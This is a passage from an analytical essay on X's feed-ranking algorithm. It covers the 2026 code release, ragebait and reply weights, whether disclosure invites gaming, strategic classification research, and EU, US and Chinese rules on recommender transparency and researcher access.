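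Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. In their account, Democrats reply to posts they object to, and because the ranking gives predicted replies a large weight, the model learns to show them more such posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) goes further, reporting that X's algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it. The study doesn't establish that, because the researchers did not vary anyone's replies or X's weights. They call for a causal test. They measured whether the posts people replied to matched their values, but not whether the replies were hostile. Replies were only 6.8% of recorded engagement. If that share applies to the 961 actions for which the researchers had value ratings, the pattern is based on about 65 replies.

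The evidence that the ranking amplified posts that conflicted with users' values is much stronger, because it comes from the feeds of all 715 people. But X has since replaced the ranker that was studied.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted a response to the study on X. He accepted that when people replied angrily to posts, X had shown them more of the posts that provoked them, but said this was no longer true. He wrote that in July X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

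The published code lets outsiders check the claimed change in reply weight, but not the claimed fall in ragebait, which is what matters to users. For people who follow each other, the reply weight goes from 5 to 20. That adds 15 to the weight but only quadruples it, so "15x" appears to be a mistake. To check the claim about ragebait, outsiders would need to know what X counted as ragebait and what people saw before and after the change.

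Experiments on users can find effects that aren't apparent from the formula. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that in an experiment with nearly 5,000 people, turning on the "For You" feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift lasted after participants went back to a chronological feed. None of the weights in the tables above is specific to politics. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes an earlier experiment on Twitter, in which users only slightly preferred the posts chosen by the ranking to those in a newest-first feed, and were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose.

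### Whether the published code is the code that runs

The repository shows how X's feed works only if X's servers run the same code with the same settings. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) doubted that they do, and one wrote of the "alleged code". There is no sign that X published fake code, but the public and running versions could differ without any dishonesty. The August code contains several features that are switched off by default, such as a second scoring method and a way to withhold a share of posts for experiments, and X could turn them on without changing the public version. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that every ranking weight in the older code was a setting with a default of zero, so anyone relying on the main repository alone would have wrongly concluded that none of the weighted factors affected ranking.

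Outsiders can check that a program matches its source code by compiling the source themselves and comparing a digital fingerprint of the result with that of the program in use. For this to work, X would have to publish everything needed to build the system and let someone independent read the fingerprint on its servers. According to its introduction, the older code lacked the top-level files needed to build the whole system. Even a match would not cover the model parameters or any settings that the servers load separately.

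Outsiders can also test the feed against the code. The August version puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth place, keeps only one branch of a conversation, and may reuse the same pool of scored posts if someone refreshes within three minutes. A browser extension like the one Epstein and colleagues used could check all of this in a few hundred feeds. If the suggestions kept appearing in ninth place, the published settings would be out of date or wrong for those users. If everything matched, that would suggest X follows the visible rules, but it could still have an unpublished rule that cut one politician's reach by a fifth. Detecting such a rule requires knowing what score the politician's posts should have had, which again depends on the missing probabilities.

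A reviewer inside the company could determine whether the published code matches the system X runs. X could save 1,000 real requests, including every prediction and label, and the reviewer could run them through the published code to see whether the same posts came out in the same order. Any hidden rule that affected those requests would cause a mismatch, and users' data would stay inside the company. The reviewer would have to choose the requests, because otherwise X could pick ones it knew would match.

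In July 2026 Musk again promised to open X's entire codebase, but the August release didn't do so. X said the release covered the code that affects a post's visibility in "For You", and the advertising code Musk had promised in January was still incomplete. The announcement, as quoted by Social Media Today, also doesn't offer outside reviewers a way to compare the published code with the system X runs.

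## The objection that disclosure helps people game the feed

When X published its ranking weights in August 2026, it held back the instructions for the language model that looks for spam replies. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the repository, X's programmers left a note in the code saying this was to make the system harder to game. X apparently thinks spammers could do more with those instructions than with the weights.

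Gaming means changing a post or an account to raise its rank without making it more valuable to the people who see it. Users have more reason to care about this objection than about the one based on trade secrets, because they see the resulting spam.

Platforms that raise this objection claim that creators respond to what they know about the ranking, that their responses raise a post's rank without raising its value, that secrecy prevents this, and that other defences would be more burdensome. Creators certainly do respond. But the teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts to get them seen had no inside information, which casts some doubt on the claim that secrecy prevents gaming.

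### Asking for replies

In the running example, the comedy page's joke (post A) scores 0.10 and the neighbour's question about a road closure (post B) scores 0.30. The weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a tap on "not interested". Suppose the page's owner learns the reply weight and ends her joke with "Comment YES if you laughed", which raises the chance that a viewer replies from 0.01 to 0.04.

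| Version of post A | Likes add | Replies add | "Not interested" adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | **0.10** |
| With the plea, and viewers don't mind it | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | **0.40** |
| With the plea, and viewers find it annoying | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 | **0.10** |

If viewers don't mind the plea, the joke overtakes the road closure even though it is no funnier. In the last row, the plea also raises the chance of a "not interested" tap from 0.002 to 0.008, and the joke ranks below the road closure again. To beat the neighbour's post, the owner has to keep that chance below 0.004.

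The harm from publishing the reply weight therefore depends on how well the platform detects annoyance. If detection is good, begging for replies gains little even when everyone knows the weight. But many people who dislike a post probably just scroll past it, so a platform that counts only "not interested" taps will miss most of the annoyance.

A reply signal can also do harm when nobody is gaming it, as X's trouble with ragebait shows. An author who sincerely writes something infuriating gets the same ranking boost from angry replies as one who writes to provoke them.

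The owner of the comedy page doesn't need to know the weight to try her plea. More replies raise the score at any positive weight, and Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* already states publicly that Threads, Meta's rival to X, predicts how likely a user is to reply. The exact weight becomes useful when the plea also leads some users to tap "not interested". Suppose it raises the chance of that tap to 0.005, which takes 0.15 off the score. The extra replies add 0.03 times the reply weight, so the plea raises the overall score only if that weight is above 5.

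This is the best case for keeping weights secret, because publishing them would help authors work out how much they can annoy viewers without losing reach. But the owner would also need the probabilities for her own viewers, which a list of weights doesn't contain. She could instead post 20 jokes with the plea and 20 without, then compare their reach. Reach varies so much by luck that 40 posts might be too few to tell, but a marketing agency with 300 client accounts could run the same test in a day.

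### Gaming, improvement and who draws the line

Suppose the neighbour also learns the reply weight and adds "Does anyone know a way round?" to her post. She gets more replies, which explain how to get to work. She has responded to the weight much as the comedy page did, but her post is now more useful.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish gaming from this sort of improvement, and also from responses that correct a system's mistakes. The two law professors argue that disclosure can seriously increase gaming only under four conditions:

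- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
- The change improves the stand-in without improving what it stands for.

The weight a feed gives to replies can meet all four conditions. Replies are a poor measure of a post's value, anyone can ask for them, asking takes almost no effort, and adding "Comment YES" doesn't improve the post. Feeds are easier to game in this respect than many of the systems Cofone and Strandburg have in mind, such as those that assess loan or job applicants, because applicants can't change their age or criminal record.

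The conditions also show that a platform could safely disclose the goal of the ranking and the data used to train the models, because creators can't change either. It could also disclose that a viewer's recent activity affects the order of his feed, since creators can't change what he has already done.

Spammers and ordinary creators need different information to game the feed. The owner of the comedy page has regular readers and a reputation to protect, which limits how often she can beg for engagement. A spammer with 500 accounts can have them reply to one another, and can replace any that the platform bans. He can learn from the ranking weights which action to fake, but his main problem is avoiding detection, and he would learn how to do that from the rules of the spam filter.

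It is often unclear who should count as gaming the feed. In *"Gaming the System"* (2019), the communication scholars Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund argue that platforms themselves draw the line between legitimate strategy and cheating, in ways that suit their own interests. They call this "platform paternalism". For example, X's 2023 code boosted posts by paying subscribers. Buying a subscription raises a post's rank without benefiting its readers, so it fits the definition of gaming, but X sells it as a feature.

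Platforms can be right to object to gaming in many cases. For example, a network of 500 fake accounts praising one another benefits hardly anyone. But "gaming" can also cover behaviour that only costs the company money, so a platform that cites gaming to justify secrecy should be able to describe the behaviour it wants to prevent and explain who would be worse off.

### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

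Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, who represents the people being judged, sees the rule and makes whatever changes are worth making to get accepted. Jury wants to judge people as they were before the changes.

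Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books because it finds that they do better. Parents respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads. One answer is to allow for the cheating in advance. Suppose the school wants families who own at least 100 books, and a family would buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the school sets the bar at 150, every family with 100 books can reach it and no family with fewer will bother. The rule works even though everybody knows it. The drawback is that a family with 100 books has to buy 50 more.

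Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the costs of cheating have a fairly simple structure, but that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. They simulated the spammers' responses from assumed costs, so the result shows that a defence can work when its rule is public if the platform knows roughly what those costs are.

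They describe secrecy as "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can work out a rule from its results. They also accept that secrecy may be necessary in some cases.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when Jury designs such a rule and then hides it, so that Contestant has to guess it from other people's results. The "price of opacity" is the error rate when people respond to their guess minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that hiding the rule made the decisions worse.

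Suppose the school keeps its bar of 150 books secret and parents guess that it is 120. A family with 100 books buys 20 more and fails. A family with 130 thinks it has enough, buys none and also fails. The school now rejects every family that started with between 100 and 149 books, even though it wanted to admit them all. These families would have bought enough books to reach the bar, but their guess was 30 too low.

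Ghalme and colleagues show that hiding a rule must increase the error rate if it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule misclassifies 5% of people, and hiding it changes the decision for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, because the published rule was wrong for only 5% of people. The other 7 or more are new mistakes, so the error rate rises from 5% to at least 7%.

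They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Keeping the approval rule secret raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096. With few results to learn from, about half of the qualified applicants were refused even though they would have been approved under a published rule. Applicants with few connections did worst.

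Secrecy probably also harms honest creators with small pages more than it hinders agencies. An agency can see the results of thousands of posts, while the owner of a small page has only her own results and rumours, and she may hurt her page by acting on a false rumour.

The theory supports openness less strongly than it may seem to. The price of opacity can be negative, meaning that secrecy can help. The loan experiment compares two versions of a rule that already accounts for cheating, so it doesn't show that a platform with an easily fooled rule would do better by publishing it. A feed also differs from a loan office because only one post can come first. If every comedian adds a plea for replies, none of them gains an advantage, and viewers have to read all the pleas.

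Platforms also change their rules constantly, and people may respond to old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and rely on a weighted average of its past versions. If each version counts for γ times as much as the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ = 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the number of different starting positions from which people could make themselves look identical. These results don't show how often a real platform would meet the worst case, but they count against the assumption that people who can't see a rule won't try to game it.

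Cofone and Strandburg also cite research in which making an algorithm transparent could improve its predictions even though people could easily game it. None of this work shows that feeds in particular would improve, but a platform can't assume that secrecy makes its ranking more accurate.

### How people adapt to a ranking they can't see

Facebook's 2018 change is the best-documented case of publishers adapting to ranking weights they had never seen. Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful interactions" between people but did not disclose the weights. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from documents that Frances Haugen leaked, that a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like, and a significant comment 30 times as much.

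Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage anyway. One party in Poland estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that divisive posts were doing well and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them.

A defender of secrecy can reply that Facebook disclosed too much. It told publishers that it would reward posts that started conversations, and some publishers then wrote posts that started fights. This objection is partly right, because publishers learned from the announcement what to look for. But a party that posts every day can see which posts spread, even without an announcement. To prevent that, Facebook would have had to hide each post's comments, shares and reach from the people who wrote it, and creators would have objected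 to that even more than to secret weights.

The Polish party's posts also show why the choice of signal matters more than keeping its weight secret. Facebook's ranking rewarded comments, and provoking anger was a reliable way to get them. Once Facebook knew this, it could change the signal or its weight, whether or not it disclosed the change.

Uber drivers have also adapted to software they can't inspect. Cofone and Strandburg mention research on drivers who used online forums to coordinate and game the company's system, and on Uber's efforts to close the loopholes as it found them. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe this kind of contest in *The Algorithm Game* (2019), in which people and algorithms keep responding to each other. Each countermove has a downside. For example, a platform that stops counting replies because spammers fake them can no longer use replies to judge honest posts.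 Secrecy is easiest to justify when it protects a useful signal that people could fake with little effort and for which the platform has no good replacement.

Reddit's choices about what to disclose fit this reasoning. Between 2008 and 2017 it published most of its source code, including the formula that ordered posts by votes and age, but withheld the code that detected cheating. It also altered the vote counts it showed on each post. According to an old help page, a post with five votes for and three against might show 23 and 21, which kept the correct difference of two but hid the real totals.

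Reddit's blurring of vote totals made it harder for a spammer to find out whether his votes had counted. If the totals were exact, a spammer whose accounts Reddit had quietly disregarded could vote, see that nothing had changed and open new accounts. With blurred totals, he might go on using the disregarded accounts for weeks. Ordinary users lost very little, since they mostly cared about the score.

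Reddit's experience shows that a large site can publish a ranking formula for years while keeping its defences against manipulation private. We can't tell whether publishing the formula did harm, because there was no version of Reddit with a secret formula to compare it with. Most feeds also lack volunteer moderators like Reddit's, who removed bad posts.

X's experience before August 2026 shows how much bad advice can circulate when a platform keeps its ranking weights secret. The January release lacked the weights, but within a day VentureBeat (2026) had published five "strategic imperatives" for brands. In what was plainly advice on gaming the feed, it urged companies to get employees to respond to announcements within ten minutes, to "artificially spike" a measure of early interest.

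By April, an article on The Keyword had given exact weights for the current ranker, counting a reply as 13.5 likes and a repost as 20. In the weights that X published four months later, a reply counted as 10 likes and a repost as 2. X may have used other numbers in April, but the public code did not include them. The 13.5 looks like a leftover from 2023, when Twitter published that figure alongside a weight of 0.5 for a like.

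Someone also built a "growth toolkit", *x-algo*, from the code X released in May, again before the weights were public. This doesn't show that any of the advice worked. Secrecy didn't stop people from trying to game the feed, though it may have made them worse at it.

### After X published its weights

X published the weights on 13 August 2026. The same day, Ryan Malk told readers on X that most people were invisible because they were still trying to get likes. Four days later, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, presented a journalist's summary of the weights as guidance on what to post. By the end of the month, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, was advising musicians to finish promotional posts with a question and to get fans to comment quickly.

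Houghton's advice, which matches the comedy page's tactic, appeared 15 days after the August release, as the objection predicts. But much the same industry had given similar advice in January, when the weights were secret. The release gave the industry better numbers, though some advisers still misread them as points that a post earns for each action.

More posting advice does not necessarily mean that more people are gaming the feed, or that they are succeeding. To measure the effect of publication, researchers could count the posts that asked for replies before and after 13 August, and the views those posts got, then compare both with the same figures from a platform that had published nothing. Copied links would be an especially good test because X gave them a large weight that had not appeared in the 2023 list. If publication drives gaming, requests to copy a link should have risen much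 faster than requests for likes.

X has kept changing the ranking since August. By early December, according to one commentator's reading of the later releases, the weight of "not interested" had changed from −43.2 to −55.72 in several steps. The penalty became slightly milder relative to likes, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708, although the commentator presents it as harsher. A predicted "not interested" tap went from cancelling out about 86 equally likely likes to cancelling out about 79.

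The same reading describes new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. If a post has the label for replies, X doesn't count its predicted replies when ranking it. X added the labels in November with the feature switched off, and later began looking them up while building feeds. The setting that turns the feature on isn't in the public code, so outsiders can't confirm that the labels affect ranking.

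X might have introduced its labels even if it had never published its weights, although the timing fits the explanation that people gamed the weights and X responded. X was already adjusting how it treats replies. In January, Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that replies no longer counted towards the money X shares with creators, a change that VentureBeat describes as aimed at rings of accounts replying to one another. In July, X began giving more prominence to replies between people who follow each other, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two more changes in October. Facebook never published its weights, yet in 2017 it began demoting posts that beg for reactions.

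The labels could support another defence, but it might also push down useful posts. If the comedy page's plea earns the label and the platform ignores the post's predicted replies, the joke falls from 0.40 to 0.00 and the neighbour's post comes first again. This deals with the plea without hiding the reply weight. But the classifier might also label the neighbour's post because it asks "Does anyone know a way round?" Her score would then fall from 0.30 to 0.00, even if the question hadn't made replies any more likely, and the people who needed to know about the closure might miss it.

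People who post may also censor themselves. In *Does the new X Algorithm Discourage Debate in the Public Square?*, imkingginger describes hesitating to ask for debate in case X treats the request as "engagement bait". This is one person's account, but penalising anything that looks like a plea could plausibly have this effect. If X published examples of what it does and doesn't count as engagement bait, people with sincere questions would have less to fear, though spammers would learn something from the examples too.

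Disclosing a penalty can even reduce gaming. If the owner of the comedy page reads that she gets no credit for replies she begs for, she has a good reason to stop begging. She might eventually learn this from a secret penalty, but only if she can distinguish it from bad luck.

### Which disclosures carry the risk

The risk depends mainly on whether the information helps someone fake value or avoid detection.

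| What the platform discloses | What someone could do with it | Risk of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and success metrics | Very little, since no author can change them | Low |
| Signals | Ask for the actions that count, which most creators already guess | Low to moderate |
| Ranking weights | Choose which action to ask for or fake | Moderate, and higher if the platform is bad at detecting annoyance |
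| Model parameters, with the code | Test thousands of drafts in private and post the one that scores best | High |
| Instructions and cut-offs for spam detection | Stay just inside the limit | High |
| Labels on an author's own posts | Learn by trial what triggers a label | Moderate, and lower if new accounts can't see them |
| Reason a viewer saw one post | Hardly anything | Very low |
| A user's own data, shown only to her | Nothing useful for other people's feeds | Very low |
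| Measured effects of the ranking | Learn which kinds of post tend to spread | Low |

Labels are the most awkward case because honest authors, like the owner of the comedy page, and spammers both need to know when a filter has caught their posts. Reddit's blurred votes left both unsure. X's test of its label tool avoids some of the problem by admitting only accounts that are at least a year old. A spammer can't probe the filter with a new account, though he could buy an old one.

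Some rules are both useful to spammers and important for the public to know. In the code that Onyx Digital Intelligence examined, one check for coordinated reply spam skips any thread whose original author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies by accounts with a high internal reputation score, and by accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and international bodies. A spammer who reads this learns how to avoid the check, but he gains little from the small threads, which X calls "low blast radius", because few people read them. Someone with 400 followers learns why X does nothing about the spam under her posts, and everyone learns that government accounts are exempt. If X had hidden these exemptions because spammers could exploit them, nobody outside the company would have known there was a policy to debate.

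For this reason, Cofone and Strandburg don't want platforms and other decision-makers to decide alone what is too dangerous to publish. A company can sincerely fear gaming and also find it a convenient reason for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg suggest showing the gameable parts to an auditor or oversight body instead of publishing them. X, for example, could let an auditor examine the withheld spam instructions and test whether they catch political arguments as well as advertisements.

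They would also have organisations start by publishing their error rates, which nobody can use to game a system. X could take a random sample of posts labelled as fishing for replies, have independent readers judge them, and report what share of the labels were wrong in each language. Suppose 4% were wrong in English and 19% in Arabic. Under their proposal, X would have to disclose more after finding such a large gap, unless it could explain the gap or show why it should not.

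## What the law makes platforms disclose, and how they contest it

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles the public to a general explanation of how platforms rank feeds, and lets regulators and approved researchers see much more in confidence. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the others since February 2024. The United States has no national law of this kind, and platforms are challenging state laws in court, mainly by arguing that the government may not force them to speak.

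### What platforms must tell everyone

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires all but small platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommendations in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The terms must also describe any options users have for changing these parameters. Platforms must explain "why certain information is suggested", giving at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article's wording appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

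This leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. They need not describe every parameter, according to *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. They have to give reasons for the relative importance of the criteria, but no figures. A platform could arguably comply by writing, "We order posts mainly by how likely you are to reply, and less by how likely you are to like them, because people who reply come back more often." Nobody could calculate a ranking weight from that.

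It would also be more useful than "You liked similar posts." The user who found a stranger's complaint about cyclists at the top of her feed could use the explanation to guess why the post was there, but she couldn't confirm her guess, because the explanation would be in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone.

The duty to give reasons is more demanding than it looks. On Instagram, an automated search tunes the ranking weights, so the true reason a predicted reply counts for a lot would be that this weight scored well on measures such as how often people come back. A platform that wrote only that replies "show what matters to you" would not be giving the actual reason for the weight.

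Meta explains its parameters mainly on public pages about each feed. The table compares those pages with the questions users ask.

| What users ask | What Meta's pages tell them | What Article 27 requires |
|---|---|---|
| How does the platform decide what I see? | The steps of ranking, with long lists of signals and predictions | The most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance |
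| Why this person's posts and not that person's? | That past interactions count, but no comparison | Nothing about particular people |
| Why did this unwelcome post appear? | Nothing about the individual post | Probably nothing |
| What do you know about me? | The kinds of data Meta uses, not the user's own | Nothing, though data protection law gives her a right to a copy |
| What can I do to change my feed? | A list of controls | Any options for changing the main parameters |

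Meta's lists go well beyond the legal minimum on the first question, but they do less well on plain language and on the reasons for each factor's importance. Verfassungsblog (2023) called Article 27 "some progress" at a time when details about recommendations were scarce.

People who sell through a platform have had a similar right for longer. The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 requires platforms to tell businesses the main parameters they use to rank the businesses' goods and services. If the owner of the comedy page sells tickets through a shop on the platform, the regulation covers the ranking of her tickets but not of her posts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws overlap with much of it.

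The regulation's exception lets a platform withhold its algorithms, as well as anything that would "with reasonable certainty" let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. That standard requires more than the usual claim that spammers might benefit. A platform could probably meet it for a spam filter's cut-off, but hardly for the fact that replies count more than likes. Article 27 of the DSA contains no exception for manipulation, presumably because a list of main parameters is of so little help to anyone trying to cheat.

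### A feed without profiling

Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their interests or behaviour.

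A non-profiled feed doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could rank all the posts in a country by their total number of likes, and the neighbour's question about the road closure would never appear, because hardly anyone outside her street would have liked it. Article 38 therefore doesn't guarantee users a non-profiled feed that shows what their friends posted.

Facebook and Instagram offered a non-profiled feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned users to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam. On 2 October 2025 a judge ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for Dutch users and to remember their choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The judge reasoned that users do not have the autonomy the DSA is meant to secure if the apps keep resetting their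 choice.

The ruling was interim and covered one country. Meta said it would appeal and objected that such cases threaten Europe's uniform system of rules. It has a point about the uncertainty. Peers observes that the case law has not clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court, so a judge in another country might send Bits of Freedom to the regulator instead.

The EU's privacy regulators have since taken much the same view of how to present the choice. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which their joint board, the EDPB, adopted in September 2026, call on platforms to show the options equally, not to nudge people towards the profiled one, and to honour their choice. While the non-profiled feed is on, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile the user. That would partly address the worries about data that some Facebook users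 raised in interviews with Haque and colleagues.

### Reasons owed to one person

Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 entitles a user to know why a platform ranked a particular post as it did. Other European rules give individuals reasons, but only in a few of the cases users ask about.

When a platform removes, demotes or otherwise restricts a post because it considers it illegal or against its rules, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the author a specific statement of reasons. If a filter cut the reach of the comedy page for breaking a rule, the platform would have to tell the page's owner, but it would not have to tell her if the joke simply had a low score. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar, relied on this article after X quietly limited the visibility of his account. An automated system had misread his post about an EU proposal on child abuse material. In 2024, an Amsterdam court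 found that X had failed to give him proper reasons.

The other rule comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a case in Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had to be told which personal data had been used and how, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. One acceptable method was to show how far different data would have changed the result.

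That method is a counterfactual explanation, the form that would best suit "Why am I seeing this?" notices. The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The right probably does not cover many posts in a feed. The EDPB says only that a recommendation might count as such a decision, notably when it can have serious consequences for someone. Recommending a long run of videos about self-harm to a depressed teenager might qualify, but recommending a post that complains about cyclists would not.

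### What regulators and researchers may see

Article 40 lets the Commission, or the regulator in the country where a very large platform is based, require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems and to provide the data needed to check compliance. According to Freshfields, an outside auditor must also examine the platform's compliance every year. An auditor could therefore compare the Article 27 text with the system itself, which users cannot do.

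Researchers need a regulator's approval to get data that is not already public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern what the DSA calls systemic risks, such as effects on elections or minors, or the measures platforms take against those risks, so a general interest in how the ranking works is not enough.

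The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. But it must propose another way to give access. The law's introductory passages add that a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

Suppose a researcher asks for Instagram's ranking weights to find out whether they push posts about extreme dieting towards teenagers. Meta could object that the weights are secret and offer to run the ranking with several settings she chooses, then give her the results. This would answer her question without revealing the weights. If Meta instead offered her a copy of its public description of the ranking, the regulator could reject the offer.

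Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. They give examples of data that researchers may ask for, including what individual users were shown, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. Outsiders lacked this kind of data when they tried to work out what X's published weights did. A separate provision, Article 40(12), lets qualified researchers collect data that is public on the platform, such as posts and like counts, without going through a regulator first.

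### The privacy objection

Platforms have a serious reason to be careful with data about what people saw. A month of someone's feed might reveal a pregnancy or a job search. It would also contain posts by friends, who never agreed to be in a study. Removing names does not solve this. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with names replaced by numbers, and reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one woman from her searches.

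Academic credentials do not guarantee that a researcher will keep user data private. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got data on as many as 87 million Facebook users from a university researcher, who had gathered it with a quiz app.

Platforms have also raised privacy objections where they were weak. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who were studying political ads that volunteers collected with a browser extension. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not bar good-faith research in the public interest.

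Most questions about ranking can be answered without raw feeds leaving the company. To find out whether a high weight on replies fills feeds with arguments, a researcher needs the share of hostile posts under two weights, but not a list of who saw them. She can send her code to the platform, which runs it on its computers and returns the averages. An average over three people can still expose one of them, so the platform might suppress any figure that covers fewer than 50. Volunteers can also share their own feeds, as the 715 X users in the study by Epstein and colleagues did, although those feeds include their friends' posts.

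When the data stays with the company, outside researchers depend on the company. In the experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, academics helped design the studies, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, found the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for later work. Article 40 partly addresses this problem by letting a regulator, instead of the company, decide which projects go ahead.

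Some disclosures raise no privacy problem. A user has a legal right to her own data, and telling her "We expect you to reply" reveals nothing about anyone else.

### What the EU has punished so far

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, its first fine under the DSA. None of the breaches concerned how X explained its ranking, and X had published more of its ranking code than any large rival. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's findings that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its archive of ads was neither transparent nor reliable enough. The third breach concerned researchers' access to public data. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* identifies the provisions as Articles 25(1), 39 and 40(12).

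X's breach of the rules on researchers' access to data is indirectly relevant to feed ranking. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer collect data independently, and X's procedure for requesting it had many obstacles. In the Commission's view, X was blocking the data that would have shown outsiders what its code did.

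X had 60 working days to report what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to submit an action plan on the other two breaches. The Commission accepted an action plan in July 2026. X is still trying to have the fine overturned. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side.

The cases against TikTok are about harm. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, lists the Commission's findings. In February 2026 the Commission objected to addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In July it issued findings on the protection of minors. In November it found that the "For You" feed can draw people into a "rabbit hole" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that TikTok had neither assessed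 this risk properly (Article 34) nor done enough to reduce it (Article 35).

All of these findings are preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reports the latest. TikTok can still respond to the findings or offer binding commitments, and the Commission may fine it only after a final decision. The Commission's 2026 findings on Meta, which also concern harmful feed design, are preliminary too.

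By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines for breaches of Article 27. It had used the article to obtain promises, most clearly from the online shop AliExpress, whose binding commitments of June 2025 included giving clearer information about its recommendations.

One likely reason is that Article 27 is vague enough for a vague text to satisfy it. Another is that the Commission can use Articles 34 and 35 to demand changes to the ranking itself. TikTok could fully meet Article 27 by telling users, truthfully and plainly, that watching one video about loneliness will bring them many more, but its feed would still show them those videos.

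### China's registry of algorithms

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users some rights similar to European ones. Companies must tell people that an algorithm is making recommendations and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, or to choose and delete the labels that describe their interests.

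The Chinese state gets much more information. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch and submit a security self-assessment. The same regulator also tells companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy" through their ranking. European regulators can order changes too, but to reduce risks listed in the DSA, and platforms can challenge the regulators in court, as X is doing.

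### Forced disclosure as forced speech

The American objection comes from fear of that combination in a much milder form. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually strike down laws that force people to express a particular message, but they are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose commercial facts.

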